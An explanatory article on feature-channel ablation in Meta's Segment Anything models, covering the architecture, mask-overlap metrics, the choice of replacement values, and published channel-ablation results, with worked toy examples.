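# Feature-channel ablation in segmentation models: finding which internal features produce a mask

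## Channels, prompts and masks

Feature-channel ablation is a way to find which parts of a trained neural network's internal activity its output depends on. An experimenter runs the network on an image, replaces one part of that activity with a fixed value (often zero), lets the rest of the computation run as normal and measures how the output changes. A large change means the network relied on that part for that image. If nothing changes, either the network didn't rely on it or another part made up for the loss.

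An image segmentation model outputs a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside an object. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, takes a prompt from the user, such as a click on a dog or a box around it, and returns a mask of the dog. Ablation can show which internal features that mask depends on.

### From an image to a stack of channels

A colour photograph enters a network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Every layer turns the grids it receives into new ones. Each grid is called a channel, or feature map, and has one number for each location in the image. In a simple case, the numbers are high where a particular pattern occurs and low elsewhere.

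Take a grey image of four by four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 9, and a toy network with two channels. Channel A holds the amount by which a pixel's brightness exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't. Channel B holds the amount by which a pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the left, or zero if it isn't, so it responds to left-hand edges. (The first column has no left neighbours and gets zeros.)

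```
image      channel A   channel B   mask logits     mask

1 1 1 1    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0     -2 -2 -2 -2     0 0 0 0
1 7 8 1    0 3 4 0     0 6 1 0     -2  7  3 -2     0 1 1 0
1 8 7 5    0 4 3 1     0 7 0 0     -2  9  1 -1     0 1 1 0
1 1 1 1    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0     -2 -2 -2 -2     0 0 0 0
```

The toy network computes a mask from the channels by adding A and B at each location and subtracting 2. The result is a score for each pixel, called the mask logit. The mask contains the pixels with a logit above zero. The dim pixel at the right of the third row has a brightness of 5, but its logit is −1, so it is narrowly excluded from the mask.

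Real segmentation networks also build channels and combine them into a score for each pixel, but they have many more layers, and nobody writes rules like "brightness above 4" for them. Instead, training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until it produces the right masks. The channels come to hold whatever patterns help with that. Some of these patterns have names, like a vertical edge, but many don't. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents. It may sit in one channel or be spread over dozens, so some researchers ablate features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the channels.

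### The three parts of SAM

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. The image encoder does almost all of the computation. It runs once per image, before the model receives a prompt, and outputs an image embedding with 256 channels on a 64 by 64 grid.

*An Unsupervised Approach Towards Promptable Defect Segmentation In Laser Additive Manufacturing* (Era, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), which uses SAM to find pores in 3D-printed metal, describes how the encoder turns a photograph into 256 channels. It uses a smaller version of the encoder than the default in Meta's paper. After rescaling and padding, the image has 3 channels of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into 768 numbers, which gives 768 channels on a 64 by 64 grid. The patches then pass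 through 12 transformer blocks, which use attention. In attention, each location takes in a weighted mix of information from other locations, so by the end a value at one spot can reflect distant parts of the image. Finally, two convolutions (small filters that the network applies at every location) reduce the 768 channels to 256 and mix each location with its immediate neighbours.

The prompt encoder is much simpler. It turns a click into a vector of 256 numbers, the sum of a code for the click's position and a learned code for "foreground" or "background". A box becomes two such vectors, one for each of two opposite corners. A user can also supply a rough mask, which SAM converts into a 256-channel grid and adds to the image embedding. Without a mask, SAM adds a learned "no mask" vector at every location instead. "Segment Anything" also reports using free-form text prompts, but only in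 an early experiment.

The mask decoder brings the image and the prompt together. It receives the image embedding and a short list of vectors, called tokens, which contains the encoded prompt plus an extra output token that will end up describing the mask. Each of the decoder's two layers performs four steps:

- The tokens exchange information with each other through attention.
- The tokens take in information from the image embedding.
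- A small network updates each token separately.
- The image embedding takes in information from the tokens.

Because of that last step, the embedding is independent of the prompt only until it enters the decoder. From the first decoder layer onwards, it contains information about where the user clicked.

The decoder then enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 locations with 32 channels, and another small network converts the output token into 32 weights, one for each channel. At each location, the decoder multiplies each channel's value by its weight and adds up the products. The sum is the mask logit, and SAM puts the cut-off at zero, as in the toy network. The toy network's weights are fixed, but SAM computes new ones for every prompt. A channel that counts towards the mask for one click can therefore count against it, or hardly matter, for another click on the same photograph.

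One click is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. With a single output, the model would learn to average the valid masks, so Mintun and colleagues had it produce three masks for a single prompt. These typically cover a whole object, a part and a subpart. A separate output estimates the quality of each mask, and the masks are ranked by these estimates. When the user gives more than one prompt, the model returns one mask, from an output token reserved for that case.

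This design suits ablation because an experimenter can run the image encoder once, store the embedding, and rerun only the prompt encoder and decoder after each change. The decoder needs less than 1% of the image encoder's computation, and Mintun and colleagues report that the prompt encoder and decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. At that speed, switching off all 256 channels one at a time takes about 13 seconds for one prompt.

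Meta trained SAM to find things with boundaries, using a dataset that grew to over a billion masks on 11 million images. The dataset didn't name the objects, so there is no particular reason to expect a channel specific to dogs, though nothing rules one out.

### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 changed

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to video. SAM 2 keeps a memory of earlier frames and the user's prompts, and uses it to adjust each frame's embedding before the embedding goes to the decoder. On a single image the memory is empty, and the model behaves much like SAM, with the same kind of prompts. However, its new encoder produces features at several resolutions, and skip connections carry some of the high-resolution features directly to the mask decoder. Ablating a channel of the main embedding leaves these connections intact, so fine detail may still reach the mask through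 them.

Text prompts brought a bigger change in how these models are used. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", example objects marked with boxes, or both, and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. A click in SAM or SAM 2 yields a single object, and SAM 3 can still take clicks, boxes and masks to do the same. It has a detector that finds the matching objects and a tracker in the style of SAM 2 that follows them through a video, both using the same image encoder.

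As in SAM, the SAM 3 encoder computes its image embedding without the prompt. A separate fusion encoder then modifies the embedding according to the prompt's phrase or examples, and a decoder searches the modified embedding for objects. The detector also estimates whether the named thing is in the image at all, and the model multiplies each candidate object's score by this estimate. Removing a channel could therefore make a mask disappear by spoiling its outline, or by lowering the estimate that the named thing is present while leaving the outline intact.

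Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) describes a March 2026 update that serves as a drop-in replacement and can track up to 16 objects in a single pass. The update speeds up video processing.

### Comparing two masks

To measure the effect of an ablation, or the quality of any mask, researchers need a number for how well two masks agree. The two common ones are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient. For a predicted mask P and a reference mask R, with vertical bars for the number of pixels,

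$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P \cup R|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}.$$

Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Suppose that a person has traced the object in the toy image, included the dim pixel on the right and left out the bright one above and to the left of it, which was only a reflection:

```
predicted    reference

0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0      0 1 0 0
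0 1 1 0      0 1 1 1
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
```

The masks share three pixels and together cover five, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. Each mask has four pixels, so Dice is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. For a single pair of masks, either number determines the other, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so a drop of 0.1 in one isn't equivalent to the same drop in the other. Papers often report mIoU, the average IoU over images or object classes.

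Overlap scores can hide much of an ablation's effect, which is a reason to look at the logits as well as the finished mask. Setting channel B of the toy network to zero lowers three of the logits (one of them from 9 to 2), but no pixel crosses the cut-off, so the mask doesn't change. Setting channel A to zero instead removes the mask's right-hand column, which is half of its area, but the IoU with the reference only falls from 0.6 to 0.5 because one of the two lost pixels was already wrong.

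The same scores measure how well a segmentation network still works when the image gets worse. A corruption is a degradation, such as noise, blur or fog, that isn't designed to fool the network. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image computed to make the network fail, and it is often too small for a person to notice.

### What "ablation" means

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage brain tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, cite work on cats in which removing a specific group of neurons in the visual cortex helped reveal what those neurons contribute to its development. They applied the same approach to artificial networks, including a small one for recognising handwritten digits, which had 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of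 94.6%. They disabled a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero, then tested the network again without further training. Disabling one of the 20 units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by only 1.4.

Feature-channel ablation is this kind of experiment. The experimenter removes some of a trained network's activity and leaves its remaining weights unchanged. In machine learning papers, "ablation study" mostly means that the developers leave out a component of the design or the training data, train the model again, and compare the two versions. Carion and colleagues mean this sort of comparison when they write that ablations confirm the value of their choice of encoder. Meta uses the term the same way in its post on SAM 3, which says ablation studies showed that a mix of AI and human labels improves the model. A search for "SAM ablation" will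 turn up plenty of these comparisons, but they show little about which channels a finished model uses for a given mask.

The difference matters because a damaged network can recover when it is retrained. Meyes and colleagues also removed groups of filters, the sets of weights that each produce one channel, from VGG-19, a larger network for classifying photographs. Most of the lost accuracy came back within one round of retraining, even after they had removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer. A test with retraining would have suggested that those filters were dispensable, although the drop in accuracy before retraining showed that the network was using them. Feature-channel ablation tests only whether the existing network uses a channel, not whether it could learn to work without it.

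Occlusion, another related method, covers part of the input image, for example with a grey square, and runs the whole network again. The result shows which region of the image the output depends on, but not which internal feature carried the information, because covering a patch can alter every channel at once. Channel ablation leaves the image unchanged and removes one channel, usually across the entire image.

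Pruning is even closer to ablation because both can involve setting a filter's weights to zero, which silences its channel. But engineers prune a network to make it smaller and faster, so they look for parts whose removal harms performance least. Meyes and colleagues name 4 of the 20 units in their digit network as the top candidates for pruning, including one whose removal lowers performance by 1.4 points. Someone trying to explain the network's output would start with the unit whose removal lowers it by 44.5 points.

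## Testing channels for one image and one prompt

SAM's decoder takes so little compute that an experimenter can test every channel of the image embedding separately for a single photograph and a single click. The experimenter can then rank the 256 channels by how much the mask depends on each. The ranking holds only for that photograph and click, because the decoder computes different weights for a different click.

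### The procedure

1. Run the image encoder on the photograph and store the embedding.
2. Run the prompt encoder and the decoder, and store the logits and the original mask.
3. Copy the stored embedding and replace channel 1 with a fixed value, such as zero at all 64 by 64 locations. Leave the other 255 channels alone.
4. Run the decoder on this copy with the same prompt.
5. Record how far the new output is from the original.
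6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other channel, starting from an undamaged copy each time, and sort the channels by their effects.

In symbols, let $E$ be the stored embedding of image $x$, $p$ the prompt, and $D(E,p)$ the grid of logits that the decoder computes. The original mask $M$ contains the pixels where $D(E,p)$ is above zero. If $E^{(k)}$ is the embedding with channel $k$ replaced, and $M^{(k)}$ is the mask that results, then the ablation effect is

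$$\Delta_k(x,p) = 1 - \text{IoU}\big(M, M^{(k)}\big).$$

An effect of 0 means that the mask hasn't changed. An effect of 1 means that the two masks have no pixel in common, for instance because the new one is empty. (If the original mask is empty too, the IoU is 0/0, so the test needs a prompt for which SAM finds something.)

The whole test takes one encoder run and 257 decoder runs, one for the original mask and one for each channel. Each decoder run uses less than 1% of the encoder's computation, so all 257 together use less than 2.6 encoder runs would. This saving applies only to channels at the encoder's output, because ablating a channel halfway through the encoder requires rerunning all the later encoder layers each time.

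Using gradients would take even less compute, because one backward pass through the decoder gives an estimate for each of the 256 channels. But a gradient describes the response to a tiny change in a channel. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that such local estimates can misrepresent a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear network, and most interpretability studies use ablation instead.

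### Following the same candidate mask

Given a click, SAM produces three candidate masks and ranks them by estimated quality. The same decoder run produces both the masks and the quality estimates, so an ablation can change the ranking as well as the outlines.

Suppose a click on a shirt gives the shirt mask an estimate of 0.90 and the mask of the whole person 0.89. Removing one channel lowers the shirt's estimate to 0.88 and changes nothing else. SAM now ranks the person first and the shirt second, though every pixel of the shirt mask is unchanged. If the shirt covers 40% of the person's pixels, comparing the top-ranked masks before and after gives an IoU of 0.4, which wrongly suggests that the channel is essential to the shirt's outline.

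The experimenter should therefore note which output the original run ranks first and follow that same output through all the ablations. This requires no extra decoder runs, because the decoder in Meta's code always computes four masks, each from its own token, and a setting determines whether it returns the three candidates or only the mask reserved for multiple prompts. It makes sense to store the quality estimates too and treat a change in them as a separate effect, since a channel that affects only which mask SAM ranks first still matters to someone who uses the top mask.

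Sometimes the outputs swap roles. Training compares all three candidates with the true mask and uses only the one with the lowest loss to update the model, so no output is assigned to "whole object" or "part". After an ablation, the output that gave the shirt might give the person, while a neighbouring output gives the shirt. To detect this, the experimenter can compare the original mask with all three new candidates and record the best IoU next to the IoU of the output being followed. Mintun and colleagues similarly scored SAM in their "oracle" evaluation by whichever candidate best matched the reference mask. If the best IoU is high and the followed one is low, the candidates have swapped places. If both are low, no output produces the shirt any more.

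Using two or more clicks avoids most of this, since SAM then returns a single mask. SAM 2 has an optional setting that replaces an unstable single mask with the best of the other candidates. This setting should be off during a test.

### Two channels, two prompts

A small example shows how the ranking depends on the prompt. It has four pixels in a row and an embedding with two channels. Channel 1 is (2, 2, 0, 0) and channel 2 is (0, 1, 2, 0). The logit is the weighted sum of the channels minus 1, and the cut-off is again 0. Prompt A produces the weights (1, 0.25) and prompt B produces (0.25, 1). For the second pixel under prompt A, the logit is 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 − 1 = 1.25.

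Removing a channel here means setting it to zero:

| | Logits, prompt A | Mask A | IoU | Logits, prompt B | Mask B | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1.25, −0.5, −1 | 1 1 0 0 | | −0.5, 0.5, 1, −1 | 0 1 1 0 | |
| Without channel 1 | −1, −0.75, −0.5, −1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | −1, 0, 1, −1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.5 |
| Without channel 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −1, −1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

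Under prompt A, channel 1 has an effect of 1 on the mask and channel 2 has no effect. Under prompt B, channel 1 has an effect of 0.5 and channel 2 has an effect of 1. The image and its embedding are the same in both cases, so the importance of channel 1 depends on the prompt.

In the example, removing a channel leaves the weights unchanged. But SAM's decoder updates the output token using the image embedding before turning that token into weights, so removing a channel can also change the weights on the remaining channels. The effects of removing channels one at a time therefore needn't add up to the effect of removing them together.

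In image classification, importance also depends on the target. *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions*, a tutorial for the model-explanation library Captum, blanks out regions of the input image rather than channels. The image is a photograph of three bottles and two TV monitors. The bottles matter most for the label "wine bottle", and the monitors matter most for "monitor". Removing the monitors slightly raises the "wine bottle" score, while removing the bottles raises the "monitor" score considerably.

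### Measuring more than the mask

In the table, removing channel 2 leaves mask A exactly as it was, but two of the logits move. The second pixel's falls from 1.25 to 1 and the third pixel's from −0.5 to −1. The average absolute change over the pixels picks this up:

$$\Lambda_k(x,p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|D_i(E,p) - D_i(E^{(k)},p)\big|,$$

where $i$ runs over the $N$ pixels. For prompt A it is (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.19 without channel 2 and 1 without channel 1. So channel 2 does contribute to A's output, but not enough to move any pixel across the cut-off.

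This is likely to be common with clear-cut objects. When Mintun and colleagues generated SAM's training masks automatically, they tested each mask's stability by setting the cut-off at −1 and at +1 instead of 0, and kept the mask only if the two results had an IoU of at least 0.95. Suppose an original mask passes this test and an ablation moves no logit by more than 1. Pixels that were above +1 stay in the mask and pixels that were below −1 stay out, so the IoU with the original can't fall below 0.95. Many channels could then have effects between 0 and 0.05 on the mask while differing greatly in their effects on the logits.

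The average logit change doesn't distinguish changes that alter the mask from changes that don't. A patch of sky that goes from −12 to −15 counts as much as a patch of shirt that goes from +1 to −2, although only the shirt leaves the mask. The average should also exclude the padding that SAM adds to make rectangular photographs square.

The average logit inside the original mask shows the direction of the effect, which neither of the previous measures does. It falls if the channel was supporting the mask and rises if the channel was counting against it. Counting lost and added pixels separately is also useful, since a mask that shrinks to half its size and a mask that doubles in size both have an IoU of 0.5 with the original.

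### Original mask or ground truth

All of these measures compare SAM's output with SAM's original output, whether or not that output was right. This is the appropriate comparison for finding out what drives the mask. To find out which channels help accuracy, the reference has to be the ground truth, a mask $G$ that a person has drawn or checked. The effect is then the loss of accuracy,

$$\text{IoU}(M, G) - \text{IoU}\big(M^{(k)}, G\big),$$

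which is negative if the ablation improves the mask.

The two comparisons can disagree completely. Suppose that the true object for prompt B is the third pixel alone. The original mask also contains the second pixel, so its IoU with the truth is 0.5. Removing channel 1 removes only that extra pixel and raises the IoU to 1. Channel 1 therefore helps produce mask B, but the mask would be more accurate without it. Someone who looked only at accuracy might call the channel harmful or useless, and would miss that it explains the model's mistake. An ablation can also replace one error with another of the same size, which changes the mask but not its accuracy.

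Li and Janson measure importance against the full model's own predictions because they aim to interpret that model. They note that comparing with the correct labels is a common alternative. Papers on ablation differ on this, so a "drop of 0.1" may not mean the same thing in two papers.

Comparing masks with ground truth makes the shirt-or-person problem worse, because the annotator may have outlined the shirt while SAM ranks the person first. Every ablation would then start from a poor score that has little to do with the channels. One solution is to pick the candidate that best matches the ground truth in the original run and use the same output for every ablation.

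### Zero isn't always neutral

The replacement value can matter as much as the measure. In the toy network with the brightness and edge channels, a channel couldn't go below zero, and zero meant the pattern was absent, but SAM's embedding works differently.

The last step of SAM's encoder is a layer normalisation, according to Mintun and colleagues. The adapted version of the encoder from Ultralytics, a computer-vision software company, ends the same way. At each location, this step takes the 256 channel values, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each standardised value $z_k$ by a learned weight $\gamma_k$ and adds a learned offset $\beta_k$, so the channel's final value is

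$$y_k = \gamma_k z_k + \beta_k.$$

Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.5 and an offset of 1 (invented numbers). If its standardised values run from −2 to 2, its final values run from 0 to 2. Setting this channel to zero gives it its lowest value everywhere, which the decoder may well process as a strong signal rather than as missing information.

The position of the ablation matters for the same reason. Zeroing a channel just before the normalisation changes the average and the standard deviation, and therefore the other 255 channels, while zeroing it afterwards changes only that channel.

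The ablated channel also doesn't stay at zero. In Meta's code, the decoder adds the "no mask" vector to the embedding before its attention layers, so the channel reaches those layers with its value from that vector. If the user has supplied a rough mask, the decoder adds information about that mask instead. The attention layers then add position codes, and each decoder layer writes information from the prompt back into the embedding. Ablating channel $k$ at the encoder's output therefore removes what the encoder put there, but the decoder can still use the channel for other things.

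Zeroing a channel also has a more general problem. If an engineer added 10 to one channel everywhere and adjusted the next layer to subtract it again, the network would give the same output as before for every image and prompt. But zeroing the channel would have a different effect, because its usual values would now be 10 higher relative to zero. If the channel were instead replaced with an average, a value from another image or an optimised value, the replacement would also shift by 10, so the measured effect would stay the same.

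### Missing information and misleading information

A standard objection to ablation is that it puts a network into a state that never occurred in training, so the damage might come from the unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the channel.

Changing a channel in SAM's embedding almost always creates a state the encoder could not produce. Just before the learned weights and offsets are applied, the 256 values at each location have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Changing a single channel almost always breaks this rule, whatever the replacement value, but only slightly. For example, replacing a standardised value of 3 with 0 moves the average by about 0.01 and lowers the variance to about 0.96. Removing many channels at once can take the embedding much further from anything the encoder could produce.

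SAM was trained with some activity missing. "Segment Anything" reports a dropout rate of 0.1 in the decoder, which means that training randomly set about a tenth of the values to zero in the outputs of the decoder's attention steps and small networks. These scattered gaps are poor preparation for losing one channel of the image embedding at all 4,096 locations.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the input that the network was using. "Spoofing" is the effect of false information that the replacement value introduces. A spoofed network may respond as if it had received a different input, or it may receive a combination of signals that no training input ever produced, which can make its later activity incoherent. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed, so a good replacement value causes as little spoofing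 as possible.

### Averages and samples from other images

Mean ablation replaces a channel with its average over many images, so the measured effect comes from how the channel differs from that average in this image. In SAM, the average can be one number per channel or a 64 by 64 map of averages, one per location. A map keeps spatial patterns that photographs share, such as subjects tending to be in the middle, while a single number removes them. The average may also be a value the channel never takes, such as 0 for a channel that is always either −3 or 3.

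Resample ablation replaces a channel with the same channel from another, randomly chosen image. The encoder really produced every replacement value, but the new channel may contain the outline of a different object in a different place, which conflicts with the other 255 channels. The result also depends on which image is drawn, so a stable estimate requires averaging over many draws. It measures the damage from giving the decoder another image's information, which includes errors caused by the wrong information as well as the loss of the original.

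The four-pixel example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that channel 1 has an average of 1 over a large set of images and that another image has (0, 0, 2, 2) in this channel. The last row uses the constant that does best for this image:

| Channel 1 replaced with | Mask A | IoU | Mask B | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.5 |
| The average, 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 0.33 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 |
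| Another image's values | 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.5 |
| The best constant, 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 0.5 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 |

Under prompt B, zeroing channel 1 has an effect of 0.5, but replacing it with its average has no effect. The second pixel needs only a small contribution from channel 1 to stay above the cut-off, and any constant above 0 and up to 4 provides it, so the channel's particular pattern doesn't affect mask B.

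Under prompt A the pattern does matter. With the other image's values, the mask moves from the left half of the row to the right half. The IoU is 0, as it was with zeroing, but the average logit change doubles from 1 to 2 because the replacement adds support for the wrong pixels as well as removing it from the right ones. The best constant gives an IoU of 0.5 by putting all four pixels in the mask. No constant can do better, because channel 2 is zero at both ends of the row, so the first and last pixels always get the same logit.

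Researchers who study language models often prefer a more carefully matched replacement, called counterfactual ablation. They change only the detail of interest in the input and take the component's value from that altered input. For SAM, an equivalent would be the same photograph with the object edited out. The channel's values would then match in the background, but someone has to decide what the edited photograph should show where the object was. The replacement still contains information about the original image, so the test may understate how much the mask depends on the channel.

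### Optimised replacement values

Li and Janson propose to search for the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. Adapted to one of SAM's channels, the replacement value is

$$a_k^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(D(E^{k \leftarrow a}, p),\, D(E, p)\big)\Big],$$

where $E^{k \leftarrow a}$ is the embedding with channel $k$ set to $a$, $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the difference between the two outputs, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over many images and prompts. In practice, they start from the component's mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent.

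They also prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average damage from using the constant $a$. Zero ablation has damage $g(0)$, and mean ablation has $g$ of the mean, so neither can be below the minimum of $g$. Resample ablation picks $a$ at random, so its damage is an average of $g$ over the picks, which can't be below the minimum either. Since none of these constants contains information about the current input, Li and Janson attribute all the damage above the minimum to spoofing.

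This holds for the average over the chosen images and for the chosen loss. On one particular photograph, zero may do less damage than the optimal constant. The proof also wouldn't cover IoU, because the search would have to use a different loss. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, and IoU jumps whenever a pixel crosses the cut-off. A natural substitute for SAM is the loss Meta trained it with, which combines focal loss, which concentrates on the pixels the model gets most wrong, and a smooth version of Dice in a ratio of 20 to 1.

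Li and Janson tested the method on language models. One task used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small model GPT-2 completes with "John". They ablated the model's attention heads and its other main blocks one at a time with each kind of replacement value:

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
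|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant does less damage than the other methods because it was chosen to do so. For the median component, it avoids about 89% of the damage from zeroing without using any information about the sentence. Zeroing also ranks the components differently from counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation well below 1, the value for identical orderings. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, for the reason given above, but other researchers had recommended it for this kind of test.

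In a second experiment, Li and Janson tested circuits, small sets of connections that are supposed to be enough for a task. They ablated everything outside a circuit and measured how well the circuit performed. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit for the "Mary and John" task by hand. Under the older kinds of ablation, a computer search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less damage than the hand-picked one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage. Li and Janson think spoofing had inflated the older scores. That is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-picked circuit is largely right.

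They also compared the method with random noise, another common way to disrupt a component. They removed the subject of a factual prompt (such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of") from the input to a larger GPT-2 model, then restored the activity of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. After optimal ablation, restoring five particular attention layers at the last word recovered 42.6% of the probability. With noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. Groups in the middle of the network recovered 1.7% on average after optimal ablation and 7.0% with noise, so optimal ablation distinguished the important layers more clearly.

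*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task, includes a variant of optimal ablation. It chooses each replacement constant to minimise the language-modelling loss on the task's data, rather than the distance from the model's original predictions. The choice between ground truth and the original output therefore also arises when setting the replacement value.

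### Using optimised values on SAM

None of these percentages come from an image model, and an attention head in GPT-2 has little in common with a channel in SAM's embedding. The reasoning about deletion and spoofing still applies to SAM, but the gap between setting a channel to zero and setting it to the best constant may be quite different.

When optimal ablation is used to explain one mask, optimising a full 64 by 64 map for that image and prompt can simply reproduce the channel's original values. The damage is then zero for every channel, whether or not the mask depends on it. Restricting the search to a single number per channel reduces this risk, but the search should still use images and prompts other than the ones under study. Even then, the constant can replace whatever part of a channel's contribution is the same across images. For example, a channel might have the value 5 everywhere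 in every image, which the decoder uses as a fixed offset. Zeroing it might ruin every mask, while the mean, a sample from another image and the optimal constant are all 5 and do no damage. Zero damage is the right answer if the question is which information about this image the mask depends on, but zeroing comes closer to testing whether the decoder would work without the channel's activity.

The methods differ in how much computation they need. Mean ablation needs the encoder to process a set of images once, and then takes 257 decoder runs per prompt, the same as zeroing. Resampling from 20 stored images takes 5,121 runs, or a little over four minutes at SAM's 50 milliseconds per run. For optimised values, *MIB* allows up to 1,000 steps with 20 examples each. With those settings, 256 channels would take 5.12 million decoder runs, or about 71 hours at that speed, not counting the gradient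 calculations. A graphics processor would be much faster, and the optimised constants could be reused for later images and prompts.

For a single mask, a reasonable compromise is to rank all 256 channels with mean ablation, then retest the top few dozen with zero ablation and with activations sampled from other images. A channel that stays near the top in all three tests is a good candidate for one the mask depends on. If a channel is near the top only with zero ablation, the first thing to check is whether zero is far outside the channel's normal range.

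## Switching off channels in the Segment Anything Model

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Free Fine-tuning via Redundancy Elimination for Vision Foundation Models*, set single channels of SAM's image embedding to zero and measured how accurate the masks were over a whole dataset. The dataset, PerSeg, consists of natural photographs, each with a prompt and a ground-truth mask of one object. The aim was to adapt SAM to new kinds of images without changing its weights, so they were looking for channels that a given dataset could do without. They published results for five of the 256:

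| Channel set to zero | mIoU (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | |
| 216 | 52.7 | +2.1 |
| 6 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| 175 | 48.7 | −1.9 |
| 19 | 48.4 | −2.2 |
| 189 | 47.9 | −2.7 |

The starting score matches the one they report for ViT-B, the smallest of SAM's three encoder sizes. They conclude that some channels are redundant or noisy for a particular dataset, because accuracy stays the same without channel 6 and rises without channel 216.

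### How far the five results go

Channel 6 may matter more than its row suggests. For example, if zeroing it raised the IoU of 20 masks out of 100 by 0.3 and lowered that of another 20 by 0.3, the average would stay the same even though 40 masks had changed. The scores also measure accuracy against the ground truth, not which channels affect the output. Channel 6 might do nothing, help and hurt equally often, or carry the same information as another channel.

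The table has no error bars either. The gaps between channels 175, 19 and 189 are less than a point, so their order could easily change on another set of photographs. Every row uses the same images, so the natural fix would be to compute the change for each image and report the spread of those changes.

Long and colleagues don't explain how they chose the five channels. If they tested all 256 and picked out striking cases, channel 216 may be the most harmful channel in the embedding, and the 2.1-point gain from switching it off may be partly luck. If they picked the five at random, there may be dozens like it. So we can't estimate from these five rows what share of the embedding is redundant.

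Zero also isn't a neutral value in SAM's embedding. Part of the drop for channel 189 may come from the misleading zero rather than the loss of the channel's information, and the gain for channel 216 could come from a constant that happens to shift the logits in the right direction on this dataset. Mean ablation, which replaces a channel with its average value, would be a useful check.

### Copying one channel over another

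If some channels are useless for a dataset, then perhaps SAM would do better with copies of more useful channels in their place. Long and colleagues tested this idea with a search:

1. Pick 50 images at random from the dataset's training set, run the encoder on them and store the embeddings.
2. For every pair of channels (i, j), overwrite channel i with a copy of channel j, run the decoder and record the change in accuracy. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs.
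3. Keep the ten pairs that improve accuracy most.
4. Try every combination of these ten, from single pairs to all ten at once, and keep the best. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

That makes 66,559 configurations in total, including 256 in which a channel overwrites itself and nothing changes. Testing every possible set of pairs would take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ configurations, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The shorter search misses any pair that helps only when combined with others, because such a pair never reaches the top ten.

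With one prompt per image, testing 66,559 configurations on 50 images takes about 3.3 million decoder runs. For ViT-B, the search took 6.2 hours on a computer with four graphics cards. Expanding the five-row table to cover every channel would take about 0.4% as many runs. Zeroing each channel once on the same 50 images comes to 12,850 runs, including one run per image with no channels zeroed.

Copying channel j over channel i ablates channel i with an unusual replacement value, channel j's map of the same image. The decoder loses channel i and also receives channel j a second time, through the weights it learned for channel i. An improvement can come from either change.

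Long and colleagues call a channel "redundant" if replacing it with another channel improves accuracy, and they call the replacement "effective". In their discussion, they use "redundant" more loosely, for channels that carry irrelevant or distracting information. But a channel can meet the formal definition even if the mask depends on it completely.

The four-pixel example from the previous section can show this. Under prompt A, channel 1 (2, 2, 0, 0) has a weight of 1 and channel 2 (0, 1, 2, 0) a weight of 0.25, and the mask contains the first two pixels. Now suppose that the true object is the middle two:

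| Channel 1 | Logits | Mask | IoU with the true object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1.25, −0.5, −1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0.33 |
| Set to zero | −1, −0.75, −0.5, −1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Overwritten with channel 2 | −1, 0.25, 1.5, −1 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 |

Channel 1 is redundant under the formal definition because overwriting it triples the IoU, but zeroing it leaves no mask. A channel listed as redundant may therefore still be one the model uses, and may belong in an explanation of the mask.

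### The gains, with and without a retrained decoder

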